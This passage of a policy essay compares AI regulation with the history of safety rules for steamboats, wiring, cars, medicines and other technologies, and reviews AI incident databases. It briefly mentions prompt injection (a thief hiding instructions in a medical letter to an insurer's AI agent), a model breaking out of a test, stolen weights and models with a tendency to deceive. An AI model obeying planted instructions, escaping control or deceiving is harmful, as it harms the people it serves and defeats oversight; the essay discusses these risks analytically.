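The curve also depends on what researchers count. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow the logistic pattern once the data include how intensively people use them. Gallup's broadest measure counts both someone who opens a chatbot three times a year and someone who works with an AI agent all day as users.

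### Many users, few hours

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it infrequently, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The survey report said that AI had spread faster than personal computers, which reached 20% of adults within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people spent using each technology.

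The range for work hours is wide because people report their use in broad bands. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that their current tracker takes the midpoint of the possible values. Suppose someone works five eight-hour days and reports using AI on more than one day but not every day, for between 15 minutes and an hour each time. The true figure could be anything from half an hour to four hours, or 1.25% to 10% of the week, and the tracker uses about 5.6%.

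The table combines Gallup's results with the tracker's, which come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| Measure | Source | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI at work at least a few times a year | North State Journal; Kemp | 21% (2023) | 53% (Q3 2026) |
| Workers who use AI at work daily | North State Journal; Kemp | 12% (autumn 2025) | 16% (Q3 2026) |
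| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | The FRED Blog | 28.2% (Q3 2024) | 39.2% (Q2 2026) |
| Work hours with help from generative AI | The FRED Blog | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (Q2 2026) |
| Work hours that generative AI saved | The FRED Blog | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (Q2 2026) |

The tracker's 4.1% for late 2024 is above the top of the range that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for August 2024, so the two series do not measure quite the same thing. Combining them into one series would exaggerate the growth.

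AI is spreading quickly. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, more than half of American employees used AI at work, and the share of work hours it assisted had passed 5%. Electric motors took 18 years from the first central power station to reach 5% of factory power. Hours and horsepower are different units, but the difference in speed is large. AI use is growing much faster than average in some occupations. In the physical, life and social sciences, assisted hours rose from 3.9% to 10.1% in the year to mid-2026, though the figure varies considerably from quarter to quarter.

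The evidence for slow diffusion comes from how deeply people use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half using it. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 adults, found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved with AI, while 55% did not use AI regularly.

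AI developers publish usage studies based on records of conversations with their chatbots. These records can show what users ask for, but they leave out workers who never use the product. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) write in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that such studies also tend to sort conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. Surveys of workers are therefore a better guide to how far AI has spread within a profession.

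Kemp found that frequent users of AI spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how they collaborate. Many firms seem to have added AI to their existing routines, much as factory owners in the early years of electrification attached motors to their old shafts.

Weak productivity figures would not mean that AI will keep spreading slowly. David showed that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after its adoption passes the halfway mark. AI assists with about 6% of work hours, so economists should expect modest gains at this stage whether it later spreads quickly or slowly.

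### How much time a regulator gains

Slow adoption gives regulators more time to address harms that grow with use. Suppose that AI agents decide 10% of the million health-insurance claims that a state's residents file each year, and wrongly refuse 1% of the claims they decide. Suppose also that the state takes five years to write and enforce a rule.

| Growth rate | Agents' share of claims after five years | Claims that agents decide in that time | Wrongful refusals |
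|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (electric drive) | 19% | About 710,000 | About 7,100 |
| 0.45 (broad AI use at work) | 51% | About 1.37 million | About 13,700 |

At the slower rate, the regulator would have thousands of failures to learn from while people still decided four fifths of claims. At the faster rate, nearly twice as many customers would be harmed, and the rule would come after insurers had reorganised their departments around the agents. The faster rate may be too high for insurance, because it comes from a survey that counts even occasional use. Even at the slower rate, thousands of people would go without treatment that their insurers should have paid for, so slower adoption is a better reason to design a rule carefully than to delay work on it.

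This advantage shrinks once insurers have installed the agent. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to move from group drive to unit drive, but an integrator can replace the model inside a claims agent overnight. If the new model misreads surgeons' abbreviations, every insurer that uses the agent may have the fault the next morning. The historical curves describe how long a technology takes to enter a workplace, but later versions of AI can arrive much faster.

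Slow adoption also does little to delay a capable attacker. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute and base their case on defences instead. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance of both wanting to cause a disaster and being able to do so with a new model's help. With a million users, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 63%. With ten million, a small fraction of American adults, it is above 99.9%. The danger would be close to its maximum when adoption had barely begun.

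Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone planning a biological attack must still obtain materials and equipment and have practical laboratory skills. These obstacles may delay an attack, but they don't depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI. Slow adoption could even help the attacker, because most defenders are organisations, and a hospital, for example, may need longer than the adaptation buffer to install new defences.

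Some attacks work only if the target has adopted AI, so slow adoption limits the number of targets. For example, a thief who hides instructions in a medical letter can rob only insurers that have installed an AI agent. But the same thief could use a model to write convincing emails to an insurer that has never bought any AI.

Most of the delays in David's history disappear inside an AI developer, where engineers can use a model as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for a supplier or rebuilding a factory. Slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would offer no protection if the model broke out of a test or a thief copied its weights in that first week.

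## Where earlier technologies did harm and which rules reduced it

New technologies have often killed people long before most of the economy adopted them. The boiler of the steamboat *Washington* exploded on a trial run in 1816, less than ten years after Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Supporters of adoption-stage rules tend to cite electricity and the internet, while supporters of frontier rules tend to cite medicines and nuclear material. A fair comparison requires asking the same questions about every case: what went wrong, who could have prevented it, which rule first reduced the harm, and how long people waited for that rule.

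### Steam boilers

Boiler explosions on steamboats had killed more than two thousand Americans by 1838, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*. In 1824, after the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, the House of Representatives looked into outlawing high-pressure boilers, but the bill did not pass. The ban might have done little good, since low-pressure boilers had injured more people, according to an 1832 congressional report cited by Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*.

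In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. By July Congress had passed the first federal safety law, but it was weak. It barred people with an interest in making engines or boilers from serving as inspectors, but an inspector's only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. The act also set no standard for a boiler to meet. It treated any explosion as evidence of negligence, which should have helped victims sue, but few did, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Shavell later put this weakness in liability into a formula. Langlois and colleagues compared explosions with the distance that passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year from 1825 to 1860, and found no measurable effect from the 1838 act.

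The second law worked better. The U.S. Congress's steamboat act of 1852 created a paid inspection service for passenger steamers. Once a year, inspectors had to pump each high-pressure boiler full of water at one and a half times its working pressure, so a boiler rated at 110 pounds per square inch had to hold 165. The act also placed duties all along the chain:

- Ironworks had to stamp boiler plate with their name, the quality of the iron and the place of manufacture.
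- A boilermaker who used unstamped iron forfeited $500, and so did anyone who ran the boiler.
- Owners needed a certificate, which required a water supply that worked whether or not the boat was moving.
- Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which inspectors could revoke for negligence.
- Anyone who weighted down a safety valve faced a $200 penalty and up to 18 months in prison.

Steamboats averaged 0.0087 explosions per million person-miles in the eight years before the act took effect and 0.0023 in the eight years after, a drop of 74%. The act was not the only cause, because the rate had been falling since the 1820s. Langlois and colleagues projected that earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the act. Their projected rates and traffic figures imply about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but only 47 occurred. The actual rate was 77% below the projection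 in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860. On the earlier trend, the rate would not have fallen to its actual 1853 level until about 1864, so the act brought the improvement forward by roughly a decade.

One reason for the earlier trend was a better pump. On older boats, the main drive shaft powered the pumps that fed the boilers, so they stopped when the boat docked, although the fires kept burning. The water level fell, the exposed metal overheated, and most explosions happened at or near a dock. Many engineers had trained for as little as three months and did not understand the cause. A popular theory was that water inside the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen. In the 1830s, researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved it in federally funded work that included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. Langlois and colleagues suggest that such research may have improved safety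 more than the regulations did, although their statistics do not measure the research's effect.

Boilers are a hard case for both sides. The component itself exploded, and bad iron would endanger any boat that used it, which resembles the argument for frontier rules. But a sound boiler also became deadly if the engineer let the water run low. One act imposed duties on the ironworks, the boilermaker, the owner and the crew, so nobody can say exactly how much each duty achieved. Langlois and colleagues give most credit to the annual pressure test of the finished boiler on the boat where it was used.

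Detailed rules could also fail. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how a patented safety guard failed after the Treasury Department introduced it under the act. Steamboats also remained dangerous in other ways. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* counted 474 deaths that year, only 80 of them from explosions. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was permitted to carry 376 people, exploded near Memphis with more than 2,000 on board. The explosion killed from 1,500 to more than 1,800 people, according to *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history* (Budimir, 2025).

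The 1852 act did not apply to factories. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that typical steam pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, partly because users raised them to get more work from their engines. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. ASME then brought manufacturers, users and officials together to write a construction code, which it published in 1915. States and cities adopted the code into law, which made it harder for factory owners to buy weak boilers, though they could still run boilers carelessly.

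### Electric wiring

*Some History of Residential Wiring Practices in the U.S.* (Dini, 2006) dates the start of home electrification to 31 December 1879, when Edison showed his electric lights in a few New Jersey houses. By 1881 one insurer had reported 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills. The danger came mainly from the installation. A generating station could send the same current to two mills, and only the one with loose joints or thin wires would burn.

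Fire insurers wrote many of the early rules for electrical wiring because they paid for fire damage. By 1895 the United States had five conflicting electrical codes. Insurers, electrical firms and architects agreed on a single set of rules for wiring and apparatus, which the National Board of Fire Underwriters published in 1897 as the *National Electrical Code*. *Electrical Contractor*, a trade magazine, reports that the drafters first sent it to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment. Although the code was not itself a law, insurers could refuse to cover a building that did not meet it, and cities later made it part of their building rules.

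Electrical appliances also caused fires and shocks, and buyers could not judge whether a lamp was safe. William Henry Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the electrical installations at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, founded a testing laboratory in 1894, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. His Underwriters Laboratories could test a lamp design once for everyone who might buy it. A lamp maker is closer to an AI integrator than to the developer of a frontier model.

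Protection against electrocution came more slowly. In 1889 a lineman died in the wires above a Manhattan street while a crowd watched, and the city began to cut down dangerous overhead lines. The code began requiring ground-fault interrupters only around 1970. These shut off the current within a fraction of a second when some of it leaks, for instance through a person's body.

Electricity is probably the best historical example in favor of regulating a technology where it is adopted. Power stations have safety rules, but no rule for a power station could have stopped an electrician from running a bare wire through a cotton mill. The size of the wiring code's benefit is less certain than that of the steamboat rules, because fire brigades and building materials also improved as wiring spread. A fall in fires would not by itself show how much the code helped.

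### The motor car

American roads had 24 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 1921, 5.5 in 1966 and 1.19 in 2024, according to *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), a table from the Federal Highway Administration. The United States had no federal safety standards for cars until after 1966, so much of the improvement must have had other causes, such as better roads and more experienced drivers.

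The figures also suggest that the standards helped. The death rate rose by 12% between 1961 and 1966, then fell by 41% over the next ten years. Part of that drop came from the oil crisis of 1973–74, which led to lower speed limits. The rate had also fallen by 35% between 1946 and 1956, without federal standards. As with steamboats, the law seems to have added to a long but uneven improvement.

The U.S. *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* provided for federal standards on new vehicles and equipment. The Highway Safety Act, passed the same year, made states run safety programmes that covered drivers and roads. Carmakers, drivers and road builders therefore all had duties. States had already regulated driving for decades.

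Rules for car makers came last. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate whose 1965 book helped bring about those rules, thought the industry had encouraged this view. According to the Federal Highway Administration, he accused car and insurance companies of funding groups that urged drivers to be careful, because this was cheaper than building safer cars. His accusation is a reason for caution when the makers of a technology recommend regulating only its users, though it does not show that rules for drivers were useless.

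In the press release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 alone. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), one of the studies behind the press release, attributes only 27,723 of the lives saved in 2019 to the standards and 12,376 to features that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. This division cannot be exact, because a carmaker may fit a feature early when it expects a rule. NHTSA was also judging its own work. But 36,355 people died on US roads that year, so even the lower figure implies that deaths would have been about three quarters higher without the standards.

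Simons and colleagues put the cost of the technology over those 52 years at about $1 trillion and the benefits at $17.3 trillion, most of which is the value they place on longer and healthier lives. They note that the results also depended on drivers. Cars had seat belts from the start of the period, but belts protect only people who wear them, and people came to wear them much more often. The precautions of carmakers and drivers made each other more valuable. In the earlier example of the 500 insurers, by contrast, the developer's fix did less good when more insurers checked their refusals. When precautions depend on each other, as installing seat belts and wearing them do, better compliance by users is a reason to require more of the maker.

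Carmakers also responded to crash-test ratings, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety publishes and buyers can compare. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) argue in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* that these ratings, along with the federal standards, improved car safety.

### Worms and automated trading

In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. It used a flaw that Microsoft had left in its database software. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, but the users of these computers had not installed it.

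Kapoor and Narayanan, in their 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite society's response to computer worms as an example of resilience. They point out that society relied on better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, quicker fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than on restricting access to computers or the internet. They concede that attackers had a great advantage for a time, when a 15-year-old could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

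Software makers produced most of these remedies. In 2004, for example, Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default, which protected even people who did not know about worms. The history of worms therefore supports placing duties on the makers of widely used products at least as much as on the organisations that use them. No law required the firewall, and the update came 16 years after the first large internet worm, so relying on voluntary action also meant a long wait for this protection.

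Automated trading is a better example for rules on use. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sale of stock-market futures set off rapid trading by other programs, and the Dow Jones index was at one point down about 9% for the day. A safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in those futures for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Within five weeks, regulators approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% in five minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these "circuit breakers" as evidence that governments can regulate a new use of technology once it becomes consequential.

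The trading programs caused the damage together, so testing any one of them might have found nothing wrong. A pause at the exchange worked regardless of which programs were responsible. Regulators also had advantages they lack with most uses of AI. They already supervised the stock market, and the exchanges could cancel thousands of the worst trades afterwards, whereas a hospital cannot undo a wrong diagnosis once a doctor has acted on it.

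### Medicines, leaded petrol and refrigerants

In 1937 an American company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law did not require the company to test the product for safety, and doctors and parents could not have known that the solvent was poisonous. In 1938 Congress made drug companies show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

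The thalidomide disaster tested the new law. A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and it damaged more than 10,000 babies worldwide whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. In the United States, a government reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence. Reports that it damaged adults' nerves had made her suspicious. The drug was still not on sale in America when doctors established the link with birth defects in late 1961. The country had fewer than 20 known cases, mostly from samples that the manufacturer had given to doctors.

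This is strong evidence for control before sale, because the same drug reached countries with different rules. It is also relevant to Anderljung and colleagues' unexpected capabilities problem, because Kelsey's demand for evidence prevented a harm she was not looking for. But luck played a part, since another reviewer might have approved the drug. The system also made some patients wait longer for medicines that would have helped them. Congress tightened it in 1962 by requiring proof that a drug works, and the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, though economists dispute how much of the fall the law caused.

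A drug regulator also has an easier task than the regulator of a general AI model would. The company applies to sell the drug for a particular condition at a particular dose, so the regulator can weigh the benefit to those patients against the risk. Drug approval is therefore partly a rule about use, even though it binds the maker.

Leaded petrol was different because the harm did not depend on how people drove. Companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly, and workers at the plants that made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924. Industry and government treated the deaths mainly as a problem of handling the additive safely, but cars were also spreading lead through city air. The US government began to limit the additive in 1973 and completed its ban for road vehicles in 1996. Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three quarters between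 the late 1970s and about 1990. The rules applied to oil refiners, who could remove the lead, while individual drivers could do almost nothing about it.

Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, also did the same harm wherever they escaped. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. A few chemical companies made most of the gases and were developing substitutes. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls.

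Even the Montreal Protocol needed enforcement. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned under the treaty, had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after China took action against illegal producers. The scientists detected the breach because the gas had to enter the atmosphere, where instruments could measure it. This kind of monitoring would not detect a copied AI model, because copying a model releases no gas that instruments could measure.

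### Uranium and encryption software

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 killed more than 100,000 people. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also kept the number down. Inspectors did have something physical to count, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium.

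Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear power is the better comparison for accidents involving otherwise harmless AI products. A reactor accident mostly hurts the country where it happens, so governments have their own reasons to be careful, and there was no arms race in nuclear power. In many countries, the public reacted so strongly to the local danger that the industry was held back. The comparison applies to a faulty claims agent but not to a model that helps a criminal attack another country, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude misuse from it.

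The American attempt to control encryption shows how regulation can fail without a physical bottleneck. Encryption software scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, and in the 1990s the US government feared that criminals would use it to avoid surveillance. It restricted exports, proposed that products include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. But the methods were public, and protesters printed the code for one of them on a T-shirt. Kapoor and Narayanan write that court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and that encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping.

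The restrictions also did harm. To comply, companies built deliberately weak encryption into products for export. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted it, so an attacker could force a connection to use it and then break it easily. The failure of these controls does not settle what to do about software that could help someone make a pathogen. Widespread encryption helped some criminals keep their messages secret, but it also protected almost everyone else from thieves. A model's ability to design pathogens might not protect ordinary people in any comparable way.

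After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed banning the online distribution of bomb-making instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the compromise Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Whether the law applied therefore depended on what the person intended, as it would under a rule on use.

### The cases side by side

In the table, the wait runs from the first serious harm or scientific warning to the first measure that clearly helped.

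| Technology | Main harm | Where it arose | First measure that helped | Wait | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Over 2,000 US deaths by 1838 | Boiler and its operation | Steamboat act, 1852 | 36 years | Ironworks, boilermakers, owners, crews |
| Factory boilers | Over 2,000 explosions in the 1880s | Construction and raised pressures | Boiler code, 1915 | At least 25 years | Boilermakers |
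| Electricity | 23 fires in 65 mills by 1881 | Wiring and appliances | National Electrical Code, 1897 | 16 years | Mainly installers |
| Cars | About 1.5 million US deaths by 1966 | Vehicle, driver and road | Federal vehicle standards, from 1968 | 68 years | Carmakers; other rules bound drivers and road builders |
| Computer worms | Billions of dollars in damage | Flawed software and late updates | Safer default settings, 2004 | 16 years | Nobody; software makers acted voluntarily |
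| Automated trading | Share index 9% down at worst | Interaction of programs | Pauses in trading, 2010 | 5 weeks | Exchanges |
| Medicines | Over 100 deaths in 1937 | The product's ingredients | Proof of safety before sale, 1938 | 9 months | Drug companies |
| Leaded petrol | Lead in the blood of whole populations | The additive | Limits on lead, from 1973 | 49 years | Refiners |
| Ozone-destroying gases | Thinning of the ozone layer | The gases | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years | Governments and, through them, producers |
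| Nuclear weapons | Over 100,000 deaths in 1945 | Governments' use of enriched material | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | 25 years | Governments |
| Encryption | Criminals' secret messages | Criminal use | None; export limits failed | – | Software exporters |

Some dates are debatable. Driving rules surely saved lives before 1968, for example, but nobody can isolate their effect from the national death rate.

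Almost all of these harms happened while somebody was using the technology, but this is weak evidence for adoption-stage rules. Who can prevent a harm matters more than where it occurs, as Calabresi's work on accidents would suggest. A spray can releases its gas only when someone presses the button, but changing what a few chemical companies made was far easier than persuading hundreds of millions of people to stop using spray cans.

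Electricity and automated trading fit the claim that technologies should be regulated where they are adopted. Steam and cars needed duties on both makers and users, and much of the defence against worms came from the makers of operating systems. In none of these cases did inventors need a licence to make the underlying technology more powerful. The duties on makers concerned parts with known weaknesses, such as boiler plate, and inspectors could often use a simple test. A pressure test, for example, shows whether a boiler can hold more steam than it will ever need to. AI has no single test like this, so supporters of frontier rules cannot assume that testing a model will work as well as testing a boiler.

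How long governments took to act had little to do with whether the rule bound makers or users. They acted within months when a single visible disaster struck an industry they already supervised, as with the syrup and the stock market. They took decades to regulate lead, which injured people slowly, and cars, which killed a few people at a time. Steamboat laws also followed famous explosions, even though the risk per mile travelled was falling. If governments respond to AI in the same way, thousands of separate wrongful refusals may get less attention than one spectacular attack that does less harm.

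Delaying safety rules can lead to avoidable deaths. American roads killed about 405,000 people in the ten years to 1966, though some carmakers already sold seat belts as an optional extra in the mid-1950s. If earlier standards had prevented only one in ten of those deaths, they would have saved about 40,000 people. But early rules don't always work. The steamboat act of 1838 came quickly after a disaster and had no measurable effect.

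Comparisons like this can show that a form of regulation is possible, but not how often it succeeds, because people who argue about AI choose the cases and successful early rules may leave no disaster to remember. Most clear successes of control at the source also involve something narrower than a general-purpose technology. Thalidomide had only a few medical uses and lead was one ingredient in petrol, so governments could ban or replace them without giving up medicine or cars.

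### Which of the features AI shares

Control at the source worked best where production depended on something physical that a few organisations controlled, and where the harm was hard to reverse and depended little on how people used the product. AI has some of these features some of the time.

Governments can count the specialised chips needed to train a frontier model and restrict their export, much as they control uranium. A finished model can be copied with only a hard disk, so once anyone can download it, it is hard to control, like encryption software. A model that stays on the developer's servers falls between the two, because the developer can cut off a customer but a thief might copy the files.

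Few companies can train the most capable models, but others catch up within months as each ability becomes cheaper to reproduce. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear controls did not have to be rebuilt every few years, whereas new digital technologies could keep prompting demands for new restrictions. The Montreal Protocol largely contained ozone-depleting gases, but a rule for the current leading AI companies can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The treaty also benefited from substitutes that let people keep their refrigerators, while nobody has a substitute that offers all the benefits of a capable general model without its dangerous abilities.

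**Some harms do not depend on use.** Lead in petrol poisoned people regardless of why the driver was on the road. Most AI harms depend on the setting, like the reading errors in the insurer's post room and claims department. A few dangers, such as planted text in the training data or a tendency to deceive, are more like lead because they can affect every product built on the model. Only a few people would use instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, but the instructions are still dangerous because neither the developer nor a sectoral regulator can be sure of identifying those people in time.

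Nobody can recall a downloaded model or a virus that has begun to spread. This is a good reason to test models before release, as the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required for medicines. Many everyday AI errors can be at least partly corrected, as when an insurer reverses a refusal and pays for an operation. But the correction must come in time to help the patient, which may depend on a quick appeal that the model's developer has no power to provide.

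## Where AI has done harm so far

Three public collections try to record all the harm AI has done so far, whereas people who argue from history choose which technologies to compare with AI. Almost every harm in the collections happened after release, while somebody was using a product, which seems to favour rules on use. But the timing of a harm doesn't establish who could have prevented it, and nearly all the entries come from news reports.

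### How the collections work

Anyone can submit a news story or court filing to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project started in 2020, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, for harm or a near miss, and for an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in the same way. A chatbot's wrong answer does not qualify if nobody relied on it. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. Editors record allegations without ruling on them and combine all reports of one event into a single numbered entry.

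The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, gives the database's totals as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. By mid-November 2026, the database's entry numbers had reached 1,828.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models instead of editors to sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly follow) and everything else, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, a total too broad to be a good measure of harm. Its entries for two days that month include a forged £154 million takeover bid that a fraudster wrote with ChatGPT, 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas, and Norway's limits on new data centres, which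 count as a hazard because data centres might raise electricity prices.

Researchers at MIT have so far used a language model to classify 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains. They do not add cases of their own.

The 55% rise between 2024 and 2025 overstates the trend to some degree. Booth (2026) reports in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, attributes part of the increase to greater media scrutiny. The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed companies, so their figures do not depend on journalists. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both years, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five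 rose from 30% to 50%.

### What the entries contain

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 entries the database added between May and July 2026. Most of the examples below are allegations.

| Type of harm | New entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | A cloned daughter's voice in a fake kidnapping call |
| Political influence | 25 | Fake television news before an election in Kosovo |
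| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | Fictitious references in a South African policy paper |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | A driverless taxi that a flood swept into a waterway |
| Sexual images | 12 | School students' fake pornography of their classmates |
| Other misuse of likenesses and false images | 12 | A picture of a non-existent intruder in a false burglary report |
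| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 | An 11-year-old's exposure to sexual and violent content |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | A trading bot that gave away $200,000 in tokens |
| Public agencies and civil rights | 8 | A wrongful arrest after a false facial-recognition match |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Secret scoring of job applicants |

Atherton warns that these figures reflect what editors had time to research. Kosovo appears often because Atherton noticed a few fake election videos and then searched back through the local press. Health care and insurance, where laws on the use of AI are concentrated, have no group of their own. A surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke is in the same group as driverless taxis.

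The kinds of AI incidents reported have changed since generative AI arrived. Booth writes that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most common systems in reports before 2023, and that reports of deepfake video have since outnumbered those of all three combined. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The share of incidents that people caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025. At most a few percent of each year's incidents happened before the system was deployed.

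Identifying the responsible company from the collections is much harder. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists the developer as unknown in almost half of incidents. Atherton told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook, reports name Facebook's owner, Meta, but not the tool that made the scam. So the records don't show how many of the fraudsters used a frontier model rather than a small program that no frontier rule would cover.

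The MIT AI Risk Initiative estimates that the rules on uses in the EU's AI Act would prohibit 3% of the recorded incidents and class another 35% as high-risk, leaving more than 60% outside the Act's strictest categories. The estimate is shaky. The Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in a pilot on ten incidents, four of eight language models matched the experts' risk levels less often than expected by chance until the researchers rewrote the models' instructions.

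### Harm that never becomes news

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass through to enter an incident database, and the biases at each stage multiply. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as the cause, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definitions.

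Suppose an incident must pass six filters to reach the database, and a shocking chatbot reply has a 90% chance of passing each one, while a wrongly refused insurance claim has a 50% chance. About 53% of the shocking replies would reach the database, but only 1.6% of the refusals. If the two were equally common, the database would contain about 34 shocking replies for every refusal. A refusal may be even less likely to be recorded than this, since the customer may not know an AI agent was involved.

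Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says that dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produces a reportable event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, adds that media-based records give too much weight to large, English-speaking companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that underreporting will grow as AI becomes routine, because the ordinary failures of a familiar tool aren't newsworthy.

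These gaps hide failures at both stages. The missing refusals are harms of use, so adoption-stage failures are probably more common than the record suggests. Failures inside laboratories are missing too, because they often have no outside witness. The study of incidents involving children assigned each case only the failure closest to the harm, and it acknowledges that this leaves out earlier failures that contributed. If a model flatters users because of its training and the product has no age check, the study counts only one of those faults.

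An investigator needs the system's logs to reconstruct the whole chain of events behind an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these logs belong to developers and deployers, who have little incentive to share what they find. Cases that courts, commissions or researchers have examined closely are therefore more informative than incident totals.

### Public agencies with simple software

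From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a program to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the highest-scoring cases, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the program gave the official no reasons for a score. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often made them repay one or more whole years of benefits over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Families lost homes and jobs, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

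The authority could have dropped citizenship from the score or told reviewers why an application looked suspicious. Neither change would have ended the scandal, because most of the harm came from the repayment policy. Officials had also pursued some groups of parents without using the program. Better software would have sent fewer families into the process, but the process would still have been ruinous for those who entered it.

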